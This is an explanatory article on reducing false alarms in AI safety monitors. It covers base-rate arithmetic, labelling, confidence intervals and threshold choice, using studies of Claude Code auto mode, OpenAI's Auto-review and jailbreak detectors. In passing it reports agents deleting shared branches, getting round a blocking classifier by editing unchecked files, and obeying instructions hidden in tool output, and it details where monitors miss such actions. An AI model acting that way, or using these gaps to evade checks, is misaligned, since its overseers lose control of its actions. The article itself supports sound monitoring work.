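# Reducing false alarms in AI monitors of code and model behaviour

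## What these monitors do and why most of their alerts can be false

An AI monitor is a trained detector that reads computer code, the output of an AI model or the actions of an AI agent, and flags what it classifies as unsafe. Software companies and AI developers use monitors because people cannot read everything that needs checking. A large code base has millions of lines, and a busy coding agent may submit hundreds of commands in a day.

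A monitor can raise an alert on something harmless, which is a false alarm, or stay silent about something harmful, which is a miss. Where real harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct alerts by a hundred to one. A false alarm doesn't itself cause data loss, but people who have to answer so many learn to dismiss them without checking or switch the monitor off. Most ways of reducing false alarms also make the monitor miss some of the harm it used to catch.

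### Three kinds of monitor

A detector of vulnerable code looks for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. For example, a website might let visitors download a brochure by typing its name. If the program passes that name straight to the function that opens files, a visitor can download the password file by typing its location. Security engineers call the point where untrusted data enters a program a source, and the sensitive operation a sink. The detector searches for unguarded routes from sources to sinks. It raises a false alarm when it reports a route as unguarded even though a check in another file already rejects dangerous names. Older detectors, called static analysers, follow rules that experts write by hand. Newer ones use a large language model to reason about the code.

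Classifiers of chatbot exchanges, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, read what a user asks, what the model answers, or both, and label the exchange safe or unsafe. A parent trying to avoid an accident might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. That question shares most of its vocabulary with a question about how to fill a neighbour's flat with the gas, so a classifier that relies on vocabulary will flag both.

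A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's machine. A checker decides whether to let a command through before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, a checker for the company's agent, Claude Code. Auto mode runs a quick check first, then a slower one on whatever the quick one flags. In one of the article's cases, adapted from an internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The checker should block this command because the deletion can't be undone and the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. If he had named the shared branches himself, blocking the same command would have been a false alarm.

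### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

Most monitors score how unsafe each item looks and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but produces more false alarms. Some systems score safety instead and raise an alert when the score drops below the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses this setup and counts a false alarm if the score drops below the threshold at any step while a model is writing a safe text, so longer texts give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If a monitor answers only yes or no, the wording of its instructions acts somewhat like a threshold. For example, Anthropic tells auto mode's quick check to err on the side of blocking.

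Every item ends in one of four ways. If it is harmful, the monitor either raises a correct alert or misses it. If it is harmless, the result is either a false alarm or a correct silence. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- **False positive rate** = false alarms ÷ all harmless items
- **Recall** = correct alerts ÷ all harmful items
- **Precision** = correct alerts ÷ all alerts
- **Base rate** = harmful items ÷ all items

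Medical papers use "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for one minus the false positive rate. Some software papers report a false discovery rate, which is one minus precision. The term "false alarm rate" is ambiguous, because writers use it for both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions static analysers with false alarm rates above 95%, meaning that over 95% of their alerts were false. A tool with a false positive rate of 95%, as defined above, would instead flag nearly every harmless item it read.

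Recall and the false positive rate describe the monitor, while the base rate describes the traffic it reads. Precision depends on all three, and it tells the person answering the alerts what share of them are real.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose that coding agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A monitor reads every action and has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The resulting counts are as follows.

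| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would see roughly 111 false alerts for each real one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the monitor classifies about 99% of all actions correctly, while one that never raised an alert would classify about 99.99% correctly.

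Bayes' theorem, the rule for working back from evidence to its likely cause, gives the general formula:

Precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

For half of the alerts to be correct, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. With the numbers above, the monitor could raise only 90 false alarms on 999,900 harmless actions. That is a false positive rate of about 0.009%, so the current 1% rate would have to fall by a factor of 111. Better recall would barely help, because even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions, precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0% at the same false positive rate.

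*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. Cutting recall to 70% at that false positive rate would lower precision only to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would lower precision to about 2%, and Axelsson wrote that at that point "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

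A higher base rate reduces the share of false alerts, but most alerts can still be false. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that must predict misconduct from an agent's first steps, uses a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in real chatbot traffic. At that rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of 44%. The 8% is a stand-in for the rate of misconduct by models, for which nobody has a firm figure. In the benchmark's results at that base rate, every alert from GPT-5.4 was correct, but it missed 31% of the unethical cases. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its alerts were false.

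The same arithmetic can make a weak monitor look excellent if harmful cases are too common in its test set. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a monitor of failed agent runs on a collection in which 144 of 165 runs were failures, and warns that no real deployment fails so often. The monitor's threshold was set to flag 10% of good runs. If only one run in a hundred failed, precision at that threshold could not exceed about 9%, even with perfect recall.

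Results from real code support the calculation. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tools, seven of them built on language models, on 24 open-source projects and modules. They judged 5,896 of 6,442 sampled warnings (92%) to be false. The coding agent Codex did most of the labelling, and a manual check of 621 of its labels confirmed 94% of them. Codex was also one of the eleven tools tested, and by its own labels it did best, with 9% of its warnings false for C and C++ and 32% for Java. Those two percentages are based on only 22 warnings per language, so they deserve little weight. It is harder to dismiss the broader finding that, for most of the other tools, well over two thirds of the warnings were false.

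### What frequent alerts do to people

Each false alarm takes time to check. Du and colleagues examined 433 alerts from the Chinese technology company Tencent's in-house code scanner, which is a static analyser rather than a learned monitor. They found that 328 were false. Developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alert, so the false ones took about 55 to 109 hours in total.

The more serious harm is to staff attention, which hospitals have studied for longer than software companies have. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, the protocol for a trial in intensive care units, describes alert fatigue as a state in which alerts have taken so much time and mental energy that staff override relevant and irrelevant ones alike. According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, only 10–20%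 of clinical alarms call for any intervention. The review regards deliberate dismissal as less dangerous than conditioned inattention, in which a nurse assumes that an alarm needs no action because thousands before it needed none. Designers cause this by setting thresholds very low for fear of misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* links the resulting false alarms to lower trust, slower reactions and fewer responses, known as the "cry wolf" effect.

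Permission prompts in coding agents create the same problem. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Each prompt is like an alert from a monitor that flags every action it covers, so the prompts' precision equals the base rate of harm among those actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled study, published in August, of how people handle these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5%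 after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

Behaviour outside the study fits the pattern. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Their settings are stronger evidence, since 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

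Independent studies found similar results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found user review to be a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, since the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who read the agent's code carefully were not significantly less likely to do so. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices were more likely to do so, at 70% against 43%, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the gap remained after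 adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample does not represent developers at large, but they make it hard to blame the Anthropic result on inattentive paid testers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that habit, fatigue and delivery pressure could also explain a long run of approvals, so such a run does not show that users have come to trust the agent.

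The comparison between people and the classifier needs more caution than the finding about people. Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and published it to justify making that product the default. The testers worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects, and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A developer protecting a live customer database might well do better than 13.6%. The fall from 17% to 5% also has more than one possible explanation, since the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked faster. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

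The largest gap in the study is the lack of data on false alarms. The study planted only dangerous commands for the classifier to judge, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic also cites the roughly 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, that include a denial by the classifier as evidence that it is "doing real work". That figure cannot establish this, because it does not separate correct denials from false ones. Anthropic did measure auto mode's false positive rate in separate, earlier tests on its own employees' traffic.

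## Measuring the false alarm rate

Measuring a monitor's false positive rate and recall requires one set of items known to be harmless and another known to be harmful. Two published false positive rates for auto mode differ by a factor of about fifty, largely because the testers counted different things, took their test items from different sources and used different methods to decide which items were harmless.

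### Choosing what to count

A false alarm rate can be measured per command, per exchange with a chatbot, per working session or per finding in a piece of code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and Auto-review approves or denies its requests to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied 7.

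Those 7 denials are 1% of the actions Auto-review read and 0.07% of all actions. Anyone comparing Auto-review with another monitor needs the 1% figure. The 0.07% figure is closer to how often a developer is interrupted, but it is still too high, because in 4 of the 7 cases the agent found a safer way to continue without asking the developer.

False alarm rates are higher per session than per command because a long session gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. If a monitor flags 0.4% of harmless commands and a session contains 25 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁵, or about 10%, assuming the alarms are independent. False alarms alone could therefore explain the payroll company Gusto's figure of 10% of sessions with a denial, even if the monitor rarely makes a mistake on any single command.

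### Collecting the test items

The ordinary, harmless traffic used to measure false alarms should come from the setting where the monitor will run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's filters for blocking attempts to extract dangerous information from its chatbot. The paper tested them on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the company's live service. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refused conversations.

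Random traffic contains few hard cases, so a test also needs harmless items that look dangerous. When choosing thresholds, *Constitutional Classifiers* set a separate limit for each kind of item. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, but up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A single average over both would have depended on how many prompts the testers took from each.

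For code, *The state of AI for security* presents Deception Benchmark, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built from vulnerable code and safe code that looks vulnerable. In one safe sample, a web page passes a visitor's input to a database, which usually invites attack, but sends it in a form that the database can't execute as a command. Other samples have identical code and differ only in their surroundings, where one might have a network rule that blocks the attack. When asked directly whether the code was vulnerable, twelve general-purpose models flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples.

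Those rates do not estimate how often the same models would flag ordinary code. While building the benchmark, AWS tested each sample on leading models and dropped those the models easily got right, so a high false positive rate partly results from this selection. About half the samples are vulnerable, which is also very different from the proportion in a normal code base. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models on hard cases.

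Confirmed harmful items are the hardest to find. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The collection therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the monitor tends to overlook the same things people do, its true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

Testers can avoid that problem by planting the harm themselves, because they then know where it is. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into working code and checked whether an AI reviewer's critique mentioned them. OpenAI uses synthetic cases for Auto-review because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. But planted harm can be much easier or harder to spot than real harm. Anthropic reports that auto mode missed 7% of attacks written by the safety company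 Apollo Research, and warns against reading that as the miss rate on real traffic.

A monitor's measured score also depends on where the tester plants the harm. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode inside Claude Code by instructing the agent to propose particular actions through the system prompt, the background text that a developer gives a model. When the testers moved the same instruction into the user's message, auto mode allowed every action. That is reasonable for a monitor that takes the user's words as permission, but a careless tester would have recorded a series of misses. The agent also never issued some of the actions, so auto mode's score covers fewer cases than the scores of the other defences tested.

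A test set should also keep failures that the monitor cannot detect from its input. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, built a monitor that checks the reports an AI system sends to its user for invented content. Of 24 past incidents in that system, 16 left no trace in the reports because a program had died silently or had never been installed. Wu marked these as out of the monitor's reach and published the number. Leaving them out would have made the monitor appear to cover far more of the system's failures than it did.

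### Labelling the items

Someone then has to decide which items are harmful, and for code this can be very difficult. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's AI code reviewer, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers hired for the task struggled to judge review comments on code they did not own or maintain. Even with familiar code, Trębacz several times thought a comment was wrong and found that it was right only after an hour of investigation. A labeller who spent 10 to 20 minutes on each alert, as Tencent's developers did, would have recorded those correct comments as false alarms.

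A few disputed labels can change the measured error rates a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the monitor flagged those commands. In a test about the size of Anthropic's, a monitor might flag 40 of 10,000 commands labelled harmless and miss 9 of 52 labelled harmful. If 10 of the 40 flagged commands turn out to be harmful, the false positive rate drops from 0.4% to 0.3%. If the 10 wrong labels are instead among the commands that the monitor let through, the false positive rate stays at 0.4%, but the share of harmful commands missed rises from 17% (9 of 52) to 31% (19 of 62). The safest practice is to calculate the rates twice, resolving the disputes first in the monitor's favour and then against it.

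AWS has several reviewers examine each label without seeing one another's verdicts or the original reasoning, and removes any sample they can't agree on from the scored set. This keeps wrong labels out, but it also removes borderline cases, which real monitors have to classify every day.

Many teams avoid the work of labelling by measuring how people respond instead. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that code authors changed their code after 52.7% of the code reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Treated as estimates of precision, these figures would give the same reviewer either 53% or more than 80%. Neither is a reliable estimate, since an author may postpone fixing a real bug, and people who react may differ from those who don't.

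User approval is an even weaker label. OpenAI measured Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate on actions that users had already approved, which assumes those actions were harmless. People readily approve dangerous commands, so Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%.

Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, and point out that this test cannot show whether any additional finding is right. A tester who counted every additional finding as a false alarm would penalise a reviewer for discovering new bugs. Testers also need a rule for labelling comments that are true but trivial, such as a complaint about a typo in private notes, because the developer who has to read them may well regard them as false alarms.

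### Running the monitor silently

Before letting a monitor block anything, developers can run it in shadow mode, also called silent mode. The monitor checks live traffic and records what it would have flagged, without affecting users. People then label the flagged items, along with a random sample of the rest to look for misses. This gives a false positive rate for the traffic the monitor will handle in deployment, which no benchmark can do.

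Wu's monitor shows why the silent phase is worth the delay. In tests on past material, it flagged none of four harmless reports. But on its first silent run in production, it raised a false alarm that would have kept recurring. Wu fixed the cause before it could affect anyone, and the monitor raised no false alarms in the next 26 days. Before looking at the data, Wu had written down the conditions for switching the monitor on, because the person who builds a monitor has an interest in deciding that it is ready.

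After the switch, the monitor raised no alerts in 12 days, so Wu reported its precision as undefined because there were no alerts to divide by. A monitor that raises no alerts may also be broken. At one point during development, Wu's monitor was connected so that its alerts had no effect, and nobody was notified. Periodically feeding a known bad item through the live system would expose that fault. The study covers one person's system, and Wu used the same AI model to help build and judge the monitor, so the study is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about monitors in general.

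A team that runs a monitor silently, without blocking anything, cannot see how an agent will respond to being blocked. A blocked agent may retry the same command, which adds to the alert count, or find another way to do the same thing. The false positive rate can therefore change when blocking begins, so the team has to keep measuring it.

### Flag rates and false positive rates

Companies often publish the share of all traffic that a monitor flags, because they can count it without labelling anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for a newer version of Anthropic's filters, run silently on production traffic. That rate counts every exchange the filters would have refused, whether the user was a chemistry student or someone trying to make a weapon.

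The flag rate mixes correct alerts with false ones:

Flag rate = (base rate × recall) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The flag rate is a weighted average of recall and the false positive rate, so it always lies between them. As long as the monitor flags a larger share of harmful items than of harmless ones, the false positive rate cannot exceed the flag rate. When harm is rare, the flag rate and the false positive rate are nearly equal. In the earlier example of a million agent actions, the monitor flagged 1.009% of all actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

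On that basis, the false positive rate of Anthropic's newer filters on this traffic was at most about 0.05%. However, the flag rate is a poor guide to their precision. At a flag rate of 0.05%, if recall were 90%, 18% of alerts would be correct if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, but 90% would be correct if one in 2,000 were harmful.

The upper bound applies only to the traffic and the unit of measurement used to calculate it. For example, Auto-review's figure of 0.07% of all actions is not an upper bound on its false positive rate for the actions it reviews, because most of the actions counted in that figure never reached it.

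### Allowing for sampling error

A false alarm rate measured on a sample is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with it. The standard exact method, called Clopper-Pearson, excludes true rates so low that a sample would contain at least as many false alarms as observed less than 2.5% of the time, and true rates so high that it would contain as few or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

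Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases. The confidence interval is roughly 8% to 30% of dangerous actions let through, which is wide enough that it could change a decision to deploy. Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% comes from about 40 false alarms in 10,000 commands. Its confidence interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%, so the uncertainty is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

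The width of the interval, relative to the rate, depends mainly on the number of errors in the sample, so establishing a very low false positive rate takes a large sample. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* harmless items, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. The monitor in the earlier example needed a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half its alerts to be correct. To show that it had reached this rate, its developers would need to run it on about 33,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

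The true error rate can be high even when a very small sample contains no errors. Wu found no false alarms on four harmless reports, but the true rate could still be around 50%. AWS had people check 100 of its benchmark's labels and they found no errors, but about 3% of the labels could still be wrong.

### The stress test of auto mode

Sampling error cannot explain the largest differences between published results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran Claude Code in auto mode on 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied how explicit each request was, how many targets it could cover and whether it concerned a test system or a live one. Requests to cancel a job, for example, ranged from naming the job to saying only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

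A fixed rule used the ticket number, the owner and the system to determine which targets each request authorised. Any action that touched anything else counted as unsafe. The agent worked in isolated containers with imitation tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus, another of Anthropic's models, applied the rule to each one.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
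| Blocked | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Allowed | 115 | 89 | 204 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

The rates follow from the table:

- False positive rate = 22 ÷ (22 + 89) = 19.8%
- Miss rate = 115 ÷ (115 + 27) = 81.0%
- Precision = 27 ÷ (27 + 22) = 55%

Of the 253 actions, 142 (56%) were unsafe, so blocking actions at random would have given about the same precision as auto mode. Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unsafe actions and 19.8% of the safe ones. The flag rate is usually an upper bound on the false positive rate, but here it was slightly lower, at 19.4%. Auto mode did better on job cancellations than overall, blocking 47% of the unsafe actions and 11% of the safe ones.

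Anthropic's own tests gave a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. Ji and colleagues measured something different, so they are right not to regard their results as contradicting these figures.

Much of the difference comes from the requests tested. Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' everyday commands, most of which raise no question of permission. Ji and colleagues put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side so that nearly every action was a borderline case. Even within their test, the false positive rate was 9% on low-risk systems and 35% on high-risk ones.

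Ji and colleagues also label authorisation differently from Anthropic. Under their fixed rule, a user who remarks that a job "could use attention" has authorised the agent to cancel it. Anthropic instructs auto mode to treat "can we fix this?" as a question and to be wary of changes to shared or live systems. Some of the blocks counted as false alarms are therefore what Anthropic intended. Service restarts, many of them on live systems, account for 13 of the 22 false alarms, though the agent inflated that number by retrying blocked commands. If 6 of the 22 were correct blocks, precision would rise from 55% to 67%.

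Some of the actions also never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, on the grounds that developers can review and undo such edits. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a file, it often edited the file that listed them. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, including 51 of the 115 misses. Counting only the 160 actions that the classifier checked lowers the miss rate to 70.3% but raises the false positive rate to 31.9%, because 42 harmless edits no longer count as correct passes. Developers trying to improve the classifier need the results for these 160 actions, though users care about the results for all 253.

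The miss rate stays high under most reasonable corrections. Tasks that removed stored files produced 78 of the 115 misses, but without those tasks the miss rate would still be 64%. Actions in the same session tend to resemble each other, so Ji and colleagues calculated their interval by resampling whole requests, and got 74% to 87%. A human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels, and reversing the other six changed the miss rate by less than 1.5 points. At that rate of disagreement, about 30 of the 253 labels would be disputed. Even if all 30 were misses that should have counted as safe, the miss rate would be 76%.

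The 81% figure doesn't predict results for ordinary work, nor does the 17% figure predict them for vague requests on shared systems. The test also measured auto mode as it was in April 2026. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more information, including whether a project contains unsaved work when a command could erase it.

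## Choosing where to set the alert threshold

A monitor's false positive rate and recall apply to only one threshold. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 harmless commands and 10 harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.9, it might flag 5 of the harmless commands and 6 of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might raise those numbers to 50 and 9. The monitor would then catch three more harmful commands but raise 45 more false alarms, and precision would fall from 55% to 15%. Moving the threshold never improves both error rates at once, so the developers have to decide how many more false alarms they will accept to catch one more harmful command.

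### Reading the curve at low false positive rates

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve, called AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

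AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, but a monitor for rare harm is only usable at very low rates, on the far left of the curve. A monitor could catch no harmful actions at false positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but it would catch nothing at the 0.009% rate needed in the earlier example of a million agent actions.

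Real monitors show milder versions of this problem. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors built on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One monitor that combined a probe with visible information had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the targeted cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Another was designed to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at its 5% threshold. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and calls the evidence insufficient, but catching none of 38 still makes a true recall above 8% unlikely.

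High recall is uninformative without the false positive rate. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, a pattern-matching detector caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. A language model judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. Because only 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, the judge's precision was about 60%.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

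If developers can put a price on each kind of error, they can calculate the best threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and count correct decisions as free. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so alerting costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average. Staying silent costs *p* × C_FN on average. Alerting is therefore cheaper when

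(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a false alarm costs $5 of a developer's time and a miss costs $5,000 in lost work. The monitor should then alert whenever the chance of harm is above 5 ÷ (5 + 5,000), or about 0.1%. If both errors cost $5, the threshold would be 50%.

With costs this unequal, a monitor can be worth running even if nearly all its alerts are false. In the example of a million actions, the 100 harmful ones would cost $500,000 without a monitor. With the monitor that had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the 9,999 false alarms would cost about $50,000 and the 10 missed harmful actions would cost another $50,000. The monitor would save about $400,000, even though its precision was only 0.9%.

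Lowering the threshold further would probably cost more than it saves. Doubling the false positive rate to 2% would add another $50,000 in false alarm costs, which would be worthwhile only if the monitor then caught all ten of the remaining harmful actions.

The $400,000 saving also assumes that reviewers act on all 90 correct alerts, which together prevent $450,000 of damage. At $5 per false alarm, the monitor loses money if reviewers act on fewer than about 11% of those correct alerts. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers who had seen 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. Dismissing an alert unread costs less than $5, so the true break-even point is lower than 11%. Even so, C_FP has to include how much each false alarm weakens people's response to later alerts, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of a few minutes of work.

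### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, but a monitor's raw score usually isn't one. A monitor is calibrated if about 10% of the items it scores at 10% are harmful, about 20% of those it scores at 20%, and so on. Developers can calibrate a monitor by using labelled test items to fit a curve that converts its scores into probabilities. If higher scores always convert to higher probabilities, the items stay in the same order, so calibration makes the cost rule usable but doesn't improve the ROC curve.

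Calibration on a test set carries over to live traffic only if the base rates match. Suppose half the test items are harmful and the monitor correctly gives one item a 90% chance of harm. The evidence in that item has raised the odds of harm ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1. In live traffic where one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 9:9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. That is just below the 0.1% threshold in the $5 and $5,000 example, so the monitor should not raise an alert for an item that it scored at 90% in testing.

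Language models can state a probability directly, but the number may change even when the evidence does not. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers for the chance that a patch, a proposed change to a program, would fail its tests. One version of the prompt described both errors as equally serious, while another described accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one and included the resulting threshold. The patch and the evidence were the same in both versions, so the probabilities should have been too, but they moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Some of that was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the change was clearly larger than when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Mistral's model often gave the threshold itself as its estimate.

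The simplest remedy is to leave costs out of the prompt and apply the cost rule afterwards in ordinary code. With the 10:1 costs in the prompt, all four reviewers' decisions led to higher losses than rejecting every patch. When Kudum and colleagues instead applied the same cost rule in code to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, losses fell for all four.

### Fixing a false-alarm budget

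Developers who can't put a number on the harm from a missed problem can instead set a limit on the false positive rate. They score a set of harmless items and choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit. With a limit of 1% and 1,000 harmless items, at most ten may score above the threshold. Lowering a threshold never reduces recall, so this choice gives the highest recall the limit allows.

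An alert budget often reflects how much time reviewers have. If a team can check 200 alerts a day and its agents take a million actions a day, the monitor can flag 0.02% of them. Setting the threshold this way needs no harmful examples, but it doesn't measure how much harm gets through. Developers still have to measure recall at that threshold, and if it is very low, they may need a larger budget or a better monitor.

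False alarms add up over repeated checks, so if a false-alarm budget covers a whole task, developers have to measure the false-alarm rate per task, not per check. In line with the rule of three, Gao calculates that the calibration set needs at least 59 independent harmless cases for a developer to be 95% confident of staying within a 5% budget, even if the threshold is the highest score among them. One of Gao's tests had only 23 such cases, so Gao set no threshold for it.

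A threshold can also produce more false alarms than intended when the traffic changes. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks in *Beyond AUROC*. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a chatbot produce something it would normally refuse. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection, then tested it on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four language models it was reading.

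Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false positive rates closer to the budget but also exposed kinds of attack that the detectors mostly missed, including some for which AUROC was high. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report recall separately for each kind of attack, at a stated low false positive rate, and check that rate on traffic like the monitor's own.

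### Putting precision first

OpenAI's work on code review began with a tool for choosing between bugs found and bugs invented. CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, is a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Each critique quotes several passages and comments on each one. Critiques with more comments catch more bugs, but they also contain more trivial complaints and more bugs that don't exist. A search procedure controls this trade-off without retraining the model:

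1. The program makes CriticGPT begin by quoting a passage of the code, then samples four versions of the critique.
2. A reward model, trained to predict how contractors would rate a critique, scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes CriticGPT add another quotation and comment to each of these, sampling four continuations of each, and again keeps the best two. It runs this extension step three times, for a total of 28 critiques.
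4. The program picks the critique with the highest value of reward score + (length modifier × number of quoted passages).

The length modifier works like a threshold for each additional comment. The longer critique is chosen unless the extra comment lowers the reward score by more than the modifier. A larger modifier therefore lets in more doubtful comments, some of which identify real bugs. OpenAI tried four settings, which produced between two and five comments on average.

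OpenAI did not know which setting of the length modifier would best help contractors grade training data. Finding out would have meant collecting data and training separately at each setting, which would have been very expensive. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. This was a better trade-off than the length modifier could achieve at any setting, because contractors could delete a false comment without losing a correct one.

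For the later reviewer built into Codex, OpenAI did choose a side. Trębacz and colleagues say that they accepted "modestly reduced recall in exchange for high signal quality and developer trust". They want the reviewer's comments to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

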